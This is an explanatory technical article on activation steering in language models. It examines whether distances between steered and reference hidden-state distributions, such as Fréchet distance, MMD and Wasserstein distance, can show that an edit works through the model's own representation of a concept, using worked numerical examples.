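# Do matching hidden-state distributions show that activation steering works as intended?

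## Activation steering and the mechanism it is meant to use

Activation steering methods change how a language model behaves by editing the internal numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Researchers have used steering to make chat models flatter their users less, refuse more or fewer requests, take on a personality or state facts more accurately. The outputs often change as hoped, but Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that it is less clear why. One way to find out is to compare the edited numbers with those that the model, or a closely related one, produces without steering. Some researchers take a close match as a sign that the edit has put a concept into the model in the form the model itself uses. Whether a match can show this depends on what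 the edit is meant to do inside the model.

### Hidden states and the vector added to them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's vector, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for much of its work, a fairly small open model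 with 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers each.

The commonest steering recipe is a difference of means. One runs the model on texts that have some concept and on texts that lack it, records the hidden states at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

In a later run, at the same layer, one replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv

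where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept.

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers and the concept were French rather than English. Two French texts give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), with mean (3, 1, 1). Two English texts give (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1), with mean (1, 2, 1). The steering vector is the French mean minus the English mean, (2, −1, 0). A new English prompt produces the hidden state (0, 2, 5). The edit turns it into (2, 1, 5) with α = 1 and (6, −1, 5) with α = 3. With α = 3, the first number is larger than in either French text, and the second is negative, although it was positive in all four texts.

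In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their vectors from multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. The hidden states come from the position of that letter. The researchers added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 test questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector did worse on the same model. Adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. Large values of α also degraded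 open-ended answers, so the researchers limited the range of α.

### Why adding a vector should work

The usual justification for activation steering is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found at least three readings of this hypothesis. The subspace reading is that the differences between "man" and "woman", "king" and "queen", and all similar pairs lie along one line. The measurement reading is that a linear probe (a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state) can recover a concept's value. The intervention reading, which steering relies on, is that adding a suitable vector changes one concept without changing others.

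They prove a version of it for the final hidden state. The core of the argument starts with the probability of a word y, which is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final hidden state and γ(y) is the vector of y. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are then λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). Adding c times a vector v to λ raises these log-odds by c times the dot product v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If this dot product is positive for every male–female pair, and zero for the pairs of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as French against English, then adding v shifts gender and leaves those other concepts unchanged.

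The proof requires that only those products remain to be computed, but a steering vector added at layer 13 still has to pass through many more layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) warns against extending the final-layer results to the middle layers, where experiments tend to find steering most effective. The survey also separates a strong hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak one, that some features are. The strong hypothesis has counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak one is very hard to refute, because any feature that fails the test can be counted among those that are not directions. The survey recommends making each claim about one feature in one model, at one place in the network and on one dataset. The claim should also specify whether it concerns the formation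 of a representation (a linear probe can find the concept) or its use (later computation depends on it). In the survey's classification of the literature, by far the largest group of papers assumes the hypothesis to justify a method.

Even when a concept has a direction, the difference of means may not match it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how a vector computed from a finite set of contrasting examples can include other factors that occur alongside the concept. In the three-number example, the −1 in the middle might be there because the English texts were more formal, and the "French" vector would then also make the text less formal. Panickssery and colleagues pair their prompts closely to cancel these other factors.

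In the mechanism that steering researchers intend, the model has its own representation of the concept, the edit sets that representation to a new value, and the later layers use the new value as they would if it had arisen from the input. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes steering methods as actually working this way: they "target specific causal variables, modify them in controlled ways, and induce predictable downstream effects".

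### Output, resemblance and mechanism

Someone who steers a model towards French and gets French text can make three claims that are easy to run together.

The output claim is that the text, or the probability of some answer, changed in the intended way. Reading the text or the probabilities is enough to check this claim.

The resemblance claim is that the steered hidden states lie close to those of some reference. Making this claim requires choosing a reference and a measure of distance between sets of hidden states.

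The mechanism claim is that the model uses the concept in its computation, through the chain of events described above. This claim is the hardest to test because researchers have to know what the model would do with the concept and then check that it does so.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each move. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers then supplied the correct written states up to some point and edited the hidden state at the token for that bit so that it represented the opposite value, leaving the printed token unchanged. A model that computes from the edited bit should apply the next move to the flipped value. The Qwen model did so on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for comparable edits in random directions.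 When the model wrote the states itself, the figures were 66% and 90%, counting only runs that were correct up to the edit. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the prediction changed accordingly, which would not happen if the edit merely pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

Few steering targets allow this test. The exact rule that takes one state to the next was known here, but nobody has such a rule for honesty or a cheerful personality. Resemblance is probably appealing largely because researchers can measure it for any concept.

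### Swapping hidden states between runs

Between reading the output and knowing the exact rule lies a group of experiments that move hidden states from one run into another.

The basic method is patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting some hidden states in one run with hidden states saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The Colosseum prompt is then rerun with the hidden state at one layer and position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that hidden state was enough to produce the change in that context. If the answer doesn't move, the information was somewhere else, or was spread over several places so that no single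 swap could transfer it.

Heimersheim and Nanda list "interchange intervention" as another name for patching, but researchers who test whether a network implements a given algorithm use the term for a swap of hidden states whose result the algorithm predicts. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network that adds three numbers first computes S, the sum of the first two. To test this, researchers run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, and move the hidden state thought to hold S from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, which neither run gives by itself. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

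Distributed alignment search (DAS) deals with the fact that a network need not keep S in a tidy block of coordinates. It learns a rotation R of the hidden state by gradient descent, such that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates makes the output change as the hypothesis predicts. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, the new hidden state is

h_new = Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_base + ΠR h_source]

where Π picks out the coordinates to swap, I is the identity matrix, and Rᵀ rotates the result back. If R happened to leave the axes alone and Π picked the first coordinate, a base state (0, 2, 5) and a source state (4, 1, 2) would combine into (4, 2, 5), where patching would have put in (4, 1, 2) whole. Researchers then score the learned subspace on swaps that they held out from training. A perfect score does not fully settle what the subspace contains. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal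 Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports a perfect alignment with a variable for lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's), which on closer inspection came apart into representations of the identities of the words. And since the search looks for whatever changes the output correctly, it can also land on a hidden pathway, downstream computation that natural inputs do not trigger.

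### What the steered states should resemble

A resemblance claim needs a reference, and researchers use four kinds.

- Text that carries the concept, run through the unedited model. This is the cheapest reference, and part of the match can come for free: adding v with α = 1 to the English states in the example moves their mean from (1, 2, 1) to exactly (3, 1, 1), the French mean, whatever the later layers do with the result.
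- The same model with a prompt that asks for the behaviour or demonstrates it. Bigelow and colleagues give a reason to expect kinship here. They model a prompt's examples as evidence for a latent concept and steering as a shift in its prior probability, so that the two add up in the log-odds. Their formula predicted the answer probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B at held-out steering strengths with a correlation of 0.98. But that is a fit to outputs, and two interventions can trade off neatly in the output without producing similar hidden states.
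- A model fine-tuned to show the behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and with them possibly the way the model represents the concept, so a large distance from this reference need not count against the edit.
- A model that never had the concept, for cases where the aim is to remove it. If someone trained that model separately, its axes may not line up with the original's. Park and colleagues show that one can transform all the final hidden states by any invertible matrix, compensate in the word vectors, and leave every output probability unchanged. Two models could agree on every word and still have hidden states that lie far apart.

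"The steered states look natural" therefore means little until one adds which model, prompts, layer and tokens supplied the natural ones.

When steering is used to control a model, the mechanism matters for how the model behaves outside the test set. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes vectors that work on average but do nothing on some inputs, have the opposite effect on others and transfer poorly to changed prompts. If an edit sets the model's own concept, there is some reason to expect it to work on untested inputs, because the later layers already handle that concept there. If it works some other way, the test results are the only evidence that it will generalize. The mechanism matters even more when steering is meant to suppress a concept, because the model may stop mentioning the concept but still use it.

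Using steering to explain a model requires the mechanism claim to be true. Panickssery and colleagues say that their method sheds light on how language models represent high-level concepts, but it can do so only if the vector is, or at least contains, the representation the model uses. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. At most one vector per behaviour can be the model's own direction for it. The others may share part of that direction or work through a different mechanism, and their success at changing the output does not show which.

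## Distances between sets of hidden states

To measure how closely the steered states resemble the reference states, researchers treat each state as a point and each set of points as a sample from a probability distribution. If a state has 3,584 numbers, it is a point in 3,584 dimensions. P denotes the distribution of the steered states, and Q denotes the distribution of the reference states.

Most of the distances in use come from research on image generators, where they measure how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. Researchers pass both sets through the Inception image-recognition network and compare the resulting vectors. In *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026) applied three of these distances directly to hidden states, reasoning that hidden states already carry rich semantic information.

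### Means and spreads

The simplest measure is the distance between the two sets' means, ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. When it is zero, no linear classifier can tell the sets apart better than chance. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) builds on this result. A nonlinear classifier may still be able to tell them apart.

The difference of means leaves out how widely each set spreads. A gap of 4 is large between two clouds with a width of 0.5 and negligible between two with a width of 400. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* therefore divides the squared gap by the total variance within the two sets:

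SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (Tr Σ₁ + Tr Σ₂)

Σ is the covariance matrix of a set, with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. Tr is the sum of the diagonal. Across six models and 38 datasets, this signal-to-noise ratio, computed for states with and without a concept, had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the model's answers responded to steering.

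The Fréchet distance compares covariances as well as means:

FD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_PΣ_Q)^½)

In one dimension, this is (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)², where σ is the standard deviation. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), which introduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID) for images, used only means and covariances "for practical reasons". The mean and covariance describe a Gaussian distribution completely, so no information is lost when the distributions are Gaussian.

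Distributions that are not both normal can differ greatly even when the Fréchet distance between them is zero. For example, a standard normal distribution and a fair coin toss that gives +1 or −1 both have mean 0 and variance 1, so their Fréchet distance is (0 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 0. But about 68% of draws from the normal distribution fall between −1 and 1, where the coin toss never lands.

A positive value has its own difficulty, since a single number shows that two sets differ but not where. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance up by direction. They take the map T that turns one fitted Gaussian into the other with the least mean squared movement, and define the share of a unit direction w as

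FD(w) = E[(w·(x − T(x)))²]

These shares add up to the whole distance over any full set of perpendicular directions. For pictures from Stable Diffusion, one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24.0% of the FID and mostly tracked how simple the composition was. The next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%. The same calculation on steered states could show whether the remaining distance lies along the steering vector or in other directions.

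### Transport, kernels and divergences

The Wasserstein distance needs no fitted Gaussians. Pair every steered state with a reference state, note the distance within each pair, and look for the pairing with the lowest average. In general form,

W_p(P, Q)^p = min over γ of E‖h − h′‖^p

where γ ranges over all ways of pairing draws h from P with draws h′ from Q. Researchers call the result the earth mover's distance, usually for p = 1 but sometimes for p = 2 as well. It is zero only if P and Q are the same distribution. The Fréchet distance is the squared version with p = 2, applied to Gaussians that have the means and covariances of P and Q. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, approximated the earth mover's distance between edited and natural states in the full number of dimensions. The cheapest pairing need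 not match a steered state with the reference state for the same input.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from functions that give each hidden state a score. One compares the average score over P with the average over Q, and MMD is the largest gap that any function in a chosen family produces. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, use families for which nobody has to search, because a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity between two states, gives the answer directly:

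MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y)

x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The estimate from samples uses averages over pairs, leaving out each state's pair with itself. This makes the estimate of the squared MMD correct on average, so it can be slightly negative when the sets match.

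The kernel determines what MMD compares. With k(x, y) = x·y, MMD is again the distance between the means. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), MMD is zero only for identical distributions. The kernel inception distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues proposed as an alternative to FID, is a squared MMD with the kernel (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of coordinates. Cubing brings in products of up to three coordinates, so KID compares skewness as well as means and covariances. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) warns that a low KID need not mean that one set covers the full range of the other, because KID compares no moments beyond the third.

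The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probability densities p and q directly:

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log(p(x)/q(x))]

It changes when P and Q trade places, and it is infinite if P produces states that Q never does. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their even mixture M:

JS(P, Q) = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum of log 2, about 0.69, which it reaches whenever P and Q do not overlap, however far apart they are. Bińkowski and colleagues point to this problem in image generation, where real and generated images may lie on low-dimensional surfaces that barely intersect. The same may well be true of hidden states. Both divergences also require densities, which are very hard to estimate from a few thousand points in thousands of dimensions without assuming a simple shape such as a Gaussian.

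For the normal distribution and the coin toss, these measures give anything from zero to the largest possible value.

| Measure | What it compares | Normal against coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Means | 0 |
| Fréchet distance | Means and covariances | 0 |
| KID | Moments up to the third order | 0 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | Whole distributions | 0.044 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 10 | Whole distributions | 0.000000007 |
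| Squared Wasserstein distance, p = 2 | Whole distributions | 0.40 |
| JS divergence | Densities | 0.69, the maximum |

KID is zero because both distributions are symmetric, so their third moments are also zero. They first differ in the fourth moment, which is 3 for the normal distribution and 1 for the coin toss.

### How far one edited state lies from natural ones

A site distance applies to a single edited state h at the layer of the edit. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses all three common site distances.

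- The nearest-neighbour distance is the smallest ‖h − x_i‖ over a collection of natural states x_i.
- The Mahalanobis distance, √((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)), measures how far h lies from the natural mean in units of natural spread. A deviation of 2 counts as 20 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, but as 0.2 along one with a standard deviation of 10. Since directions with hardly any variance can dominate the result, Liu and Chen keep the 200 directions of greatest variance (the top principal components) and divide whatever lies outside them by the smallest variance they kept.
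- The local PCA residual treats the natural states near h as a flat sheet. Liu and Chen take 30 neighbouring natural states and find the directions that account for 95% of their variance. If U holds these directions as columns and x_i is the natural state at the centre of the patch, the residual is ‖(I − UUᵀ)(h − x_i)‖, the part of the gap that sticks out of the sheet.

One of these distances can be zero for a state while another is large. When a model represents the days of the week on a circle, the centre is the mean of the natural states, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, but its nearest-neighbour distance is the circle's full radius. If the natural states lie along a line segment, a state on the same line but far beyond the segment's end has a local PCA residual of zero, while the other two distances are large. Steering with a large α can produce such a state.

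None of the three measures depends on which input h belongs to. The nearest-neighbour distance could be zero even if an edit replaced the state of an English sentence with the natural state of an unrelated French one. In Liu and Chen's experiments, nearest-neighbour distances and local PCA residuals were also poor indicators of whether a successful edit had worked through a hidden pathway.

### Two edits with a distance of zero

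Distances between sets have the same gap, and two dimensions are enough to show it. Suppose the unsteered states follow a Gaussian distribution with mean (−2, 0) and the reference states follow one with mean (2, 0). In both, each coordinate has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated. Consider two edits:

A: (x, y) → (x + 4, y)

B: (x, y) → (x + 4, −y)

After either edit, the first coordinate is normal with mean 2 and variance 1. The second is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, because flipping the sign of a coordinate distributed symmetrically around zero doesn't change its distribution. Both edits therefore produce the reference distribution exactly, so every distance in the table is zero. Site distances cannot distinguish the edits, since the states from B are just as typical of the reference as the states from A.

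Suppose the first coordinate stores a sentence's language and the second stores its tense, positive for past and negative for future. The state (−2, 1.5) belongs to an English sentence about the past. Edit A changes it to (2, 1.5), which is French and past, while edit B changes it to (2, −1.5), which is French and future. The distributions match perfectly under edit B even though it reverses the tense of every sentence.

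The two edits differ in how far they move the states. A moves each state by 4, so its mean squared displacement is 16. B also changes the second coordinate from y to −y, which adds (2y)² = 4y² to the squared displacement. Since y² averages 1, the mean squared displacement of B is 16 + 4 = 20. The squared Wasserstein distance between the unsteered and reference distributions is 16, so no edit that produces the reference distribution can have a smaller mean squared displacement than A.

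But a small displacement doesn't prove that an edit has kept the right information. If the model stored tense with opposite signs in English and French, B would be the correct edit and A would get the tenses wrong. The mean squared displacement can't distinguish a reversal from a total loss of information. An edit that replaced the input with a random reference state would also score 20, with 16 from the gap between the means and 2 from the variance of each of the two independent draws.

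Telling A from B requires paired states, so that each state is compared with the reference state for the same input. If the correct French state keeps y, the mean squared error against it is 0 for A and 4 for B. Grant and colleagues report a paired distance like this alongside the earth mover's distance. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* makes the same point about predicted microscope images, where distances between pooled sets cannot test whether the prediction for each cell is correct. Pairing is easy when the reference is a prompted model, because one can run every question with and without the prompt. A collection of unrelated texts that carry the concept has no such pairs.

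### Choices that change the value

Two samples from the same distribution have slightly different means, and in many dimensions the differences add up. For two samples of 1,000 states each from a standard normal distribution in 3,584 dimensions, the squared difference between the sample means averages 0.002 per coordinate. Summed over all coordinates, that is about 7.2, although the true distance is zero.

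The Fréchet distance also requires a covariance matrix, which for 3,584 coordinates has more than six million distinct entries. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test pictures of the standard image collection CIFAR-10. The true distance between these sets is presumably close to zero, but with 10,000 pictures the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) estimate was about 8.1 and still falling as the sample grew. The kernel Inception distance (KID) estimate was essentially zero with 2,000 pictures. Repeated FID estimates agreed closely, which can make a badly wrong value look reliable.

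Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the bias with N samples is roughly K/N, where K depends on the generator, so using the same N in every comparison does not equalize the bias. Two networks of the same design swapped places in the ranking as N changed, and two steering methods could do the same. To correct for the bias, Chong and Forsyth compute the distance for several values of N, plot it against 1/N and extend the line to 1/N = 0.

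A few very large activations can also dominate the measured distance. Li and colleagues found some activations that were orders of magnitude larger than the rest in the models they studied. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated and one has a standard deviation of 1,000 in the reference set and 1,100 in the steered set. That difference adds 100² = 10,000 to the Fréchet distance. If the standard deviation of each of the other 3,583 coordinates doubled from 1 to 2, together they would add only 3,583.

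It helps to rescale the coordinates before computing a distance. When Li and colleagues trained their steering method, they subtracted each coordinate's median and divided by its interquartile range, because outliers inflate the standard deviation. They rescaled the source and target states separately, but a distance calculation should use the same constants for both sets. Otherwise, the rescaling will remove some of the differences that the distance is meant to measure.

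MMD with a Gaussian kernel depends on the bandwidth σ. In the coin-toss example, raising σ from 1 to 10 shrank the squared MMD by a factor of about six million. A common default is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of sample points (*Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling*, 2026). According to *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015), this puts σ² near twice the total variance, so the very large activations set the scale for all the others. Li and colleagues instead set the kernel variance to about the squared length of the linear steering vector, which gave 4,000, 7,000 and 26,000 for their three models. Each choice is reasonable for its model, but it puts MMD values from different models on different scales.

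Changing the layer changes the features that the distance compares. Lee and Kim describe a parallel in video, where flicker barely affects the Fréchet distance with features from one network but affects it more clearly with features from another. For difference-of-means edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Grant and colleagues plotted the states at layer 10, where the earth mover's distance was lowest, but reported the average distance over all layers. Reporting only the distance at the best layer would make the match look closer than it is in most of the model.

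Pooling states over tokens can hide an edit. If steering shifts the states at one position in a hundred by v, the pooled mean moves by v/100, and the squared difference of means is 10,000 times smaller than at the steered positions alone. Pooling can also create a difference unrelated to the concept, for instance if the steered texts contain more punctuation than the reference texts. Li and colleagues edit only the token that marks a blank line between reasoning steps, so those tokens are a natural set of positions to compare. States from the same text also resemble one another, so 10,000 tokens from 50 texts provide much less information than 10,000 independent samples.

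### Baselines

A Fréchet distance of 5,000 is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the distance between the unsteered states and the target. That distance was about 8,200 in Li and colleagues' smallest model and about 67,600 in their largest. Reducing it to 5,000 would close about 39% of the gap in the smallest model and about 93% in the largest.

The unsteered states show how large the distance was before the edit. Splitting the reference set into two halves and measuring the distance between them shows how small it could get, since that distance comes only from natural variation and estimation error. The halves should not share texts, and they should be as large as the sets in the main comparison. Grant and colleagues similarly compared natural states with each other, and the earth mover's distance was larger for edited states in all three kinds of edit they tested. In Bińkowski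 and colleagues' experiment with photographs of bedrooms, real pictures from the test set had an FID of 2.49, while the best generator had an FID of about 32, so sampling error cannot explain most of the generator's distance.

The two baselines combine into the share of the gap that steering leaves open:

remaining share = (D_steered − D_halves) / (D_unsteered − D_halves)

If the distance is 500 for the unsteered states, 100 for the steered states and 40 between the two halves, the remaining share is (100 − 40)/(500 − 40), or 13%. A shift by the difference of means is a useful third baseline, because a more elaborate method must improve on it to show that it has matched more than the means.

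## The argument from matching states to a working mechanism

If a steering method closes 98% of the gap between the unsteered states and the reference states, it is natural to conclude that the method works because it makes the model represent the concept as it does in the reference runs. Li and colleagues come close to this conclusion. Their method, which shortens the reasoning of language models, brought the steered states on average 5.4 times closer to the target states than a linear method did, and they call this "a strong quantitative explanation" for the method's performance on the task.

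*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reports a similar comparison for models that control robots. Steering moved the mean of the hidden states towards their mean in successful attempts. The hidden states stayed near that mean throughout the steered attempts that succeeded, but moved only part of the way or drifted back in those that failed. The paper presents this as confirmation that these regions of hidden-state space are "linked to task execution".

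A small distance leads to a claim about mechanism only with the help of four premises:

1. The reference states carry the concept, and the concept is what sets them apart from the unsteered states.
2. The distance would be larger if the steered states still differed from the reference states in a way that matters.
3. The match did not follow automatically from how the method was built.
4. The later layers treat the steered states as they treat the reference states.
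5. Therefore, steering works by encoding the concept.

The premise about construction excludes matches that the steering method guarantees, such as the equal means that result from adding the difference of means with α = 1. The premise about later layers links the match in hidden states to the model's computation.

### Identical states

The argument is strongest when the distance is zero for every single input. Take a model with 28 layers and edit its states at layer 14. Suppose that, for each input, the edited state at every token position equals the state at the same position in a reference run of the same model. Write H for the full list of states at layer 14 and g for everything that layers 15 to 28 compute from it. Then

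H_steered = H_reference, so g(H_steered) = g(H_reference)

Every later hidden state and output probability is the same in both runs. If the match holds for each new token, the steered model is as likely as the reference run to produce any given text.

When the steered and reference states are identical, the argument needs only the premise about the reference. There is no difference for a distance measure to miss, and the later layers must compute the same thing from both, whether or not the match was built in. If the reference run writes French because its states at layer 14 encode French, the steered run does so for the same reason. But the states match in every respect, so if the reference run is also more formal, the match cannot show whether the later layers responded to the language or to the formality.

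Exact matches are possible in principle. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) builds on a proof that changing a weight matrix and a bias vector separately for each token can perfectly reproduce the effect of a deleted part of a prompt. But computing those changes requires running the model with the deleted part in place, and a steering vector fixed in advance cannot be adjusted this way for each token. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steering almost surely produces states that no prompt could produce, and leaves open how close the steered states can come to those of a prompt. In practice, researchers therefore have to work with something weaker than an exact match.

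### Weaker kinds of match

The distances in the previous section compare sets of states. If H has the same distribution over inputs in the steered and reference runs, so does g(H), and the overall share of French answers or refusals will be the same. However, the outputs for individual inputs can still differ. Suppose the reference model agrees with the user on 50 of 100 questions, the 50 where the user is right. A steered model could agree on the other 50 instead and produce the same distribution of answers while getting all 100 wrong. Similarly, the edit that reversed the tense of every sentence preserved the distribution of hidden states while changing the state for each sentence.

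Even the guarantee about overall shares requires the joint distribution of states across all positions to match. Suppose a noun and its adjective each carry a gender, +1 or −1, and the two genders are always the same in the reference runs and always opposite in the steered runs. If each value occurs half the time at each position in both sets of runs, a distance that compares the states one position at a time is zero, even though the steered adjectives never agree with their nouns.

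Matching only means and covariances ignores still more of the distribution. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, drew synthetic states from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of natural states. Apart from sampling error, the Fréchet distance between the two sets is zero. The researchers then measured how much the next layers lengthened or shortened each state. Natural states generally grew, while synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the layer with the clearest separation, the probability that a random natural state grew more than a random synthetic one was 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo.

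If the distance is Fréchet, this is a direct counterexample to two of the premises, because the distance misses a difference that the later layers respond to. It is less clear how much the difference matters for the output. The growth of the synthetic states approached the natural rate as they passed through more layers, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

Another way to weaken the match is to restrict it to one token. Shih and colleagues gave models worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers among the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. At one layer, they then replaced the state of the prompt's last token with the exact state from a run with the correct examples. For comparison, they also replaced that token's state at every later layer, which led the models to prefer the right answer on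 all 64 test prompts. The single replacement produced 1.4% of that gain in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama, where the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The patch had almost no effect, even though every distance between the patched and reference states is zero at that token and layer. This is probably because the last token continues to draw on the earlier tokens through attention, and those still contain the shuffled examples. But editing a single token was enough in the state-tracking task. Whether one position is enough depends on which positions the later layers get the information from.

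The same problem affects references that come from a prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) describe prompting as a kind of steering. They take a response the model wrote under a steering prompt and run it with and without that prompt. At each response token, the difference between the two states is the edit the prompt makes. Adding these differences to the unprompted run at one layer exactly reproduces the response's prompted states at that layer. But in the prompted run, later layers can still attend to the prompt's tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore point out that a one-layer edit truly replicates prompting only if the later layers take no further information from the prompt.

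They also found that the size of the edit varies greatly from token to token. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Suppose a prompt moves one token in ten by 10 units along some direction and does not move the other nine. A constant steering vector of length 1 gives the same average shift, but it moves the first token by only a tenth of the right amount and also moves the nine that should not change. *Transmuting prompts into weights* shows that the single vector with the smallest squared error is the mean of the token-specific vectors, so even the best constant vector can match the average shift while being wrong at every token.

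When the reference is a fine-tuned model, its later layers can compute a function other than g, so the same states can lead to different results. The exact-match argument still works if fine-tuning changed only the layers before the point where the states are compared. Otherwise, researchers can patch the fine-tuned model's states into the original model and see whether they produce the behaviour there. If they don't, a match with those states is little evidence that steering works as intended.

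### What a small distance guarantees

Real matches are approximate, so the question becomes how much the output can differ when the states differ a little. Let f(h) be any number that the later layers compute from a hidden state h, such as the probability of refusing a request, while the states at other positions stay the same. The function f is Lipschitz with constant L if

|f(h) − f(h′)| ≤ L‖h − h′‖

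for all h and h′, which means that moving the state by one unit never changes f by more than L.

Now pair draws h from the steered distribution P with draws h′ from the reference distribution Q, in any way γ that preserves how often each state occurs. Then

|E_P f − E_Q f| = |E_γ[f(h) − f(h′)]| ≤ E_γ|f(h) − f(h′)| ≤ L·E_γ‖h − h′‖

This holds for every pairing, including the cheapest, whose average distance is the Wasserstein distance with p = 1. Hence

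|E_P f − E_Q f| ≤ L·W₁(P, Q)

The inequality is the best formal support for drawing conclusions from a small distance. It applies to any later quantity that has a Lipschitz constant, including the activity of a single neuron in a later layer. However, it limits only the difference in averages, so large errors on individual inputs can cancel out. MMD gives a similar bound for functions in the family that its kernel defines. The Fréchet distance gives no such bound. It is zero between the normal distribution and the coin toss, but |x|, which has L = 1, averages about 0.80 for the first and 1 for the second.

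The usefulness of the bound depends on L. Suppose a state has two coordinates, (x, y), and the later layers ignore x and refuse with probability

f = 1/(1 + e^(−30y))

To keep the arithmetic short, let all the states in each set be the same.

| Set of states | Coordinates | Distance from reference | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (10, 0.1) | 0 | 95% |
| Unsteered | (0, −0.1) | 10.002 | 5% |
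| After edit C | (10, −0.1) | 0.2 | 5% |
| After edit D | (0, 0.1) | 10 | 95% |

Edit C closes 98% of the gap but has no effect on refusals, while edit D closes almost none of it and has the full effect. The bound allows for C's failure. The steepest slope of f is 30/4 = 7.5, so L = 7.5 and the bound on the difference in refusal probabilities is 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5, which is no restriction because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee a difference of at most 5 percentage points, the distance would have to be no more than 0.05/7.5, or about 0.007, which is less than a thousandth of the original gap.

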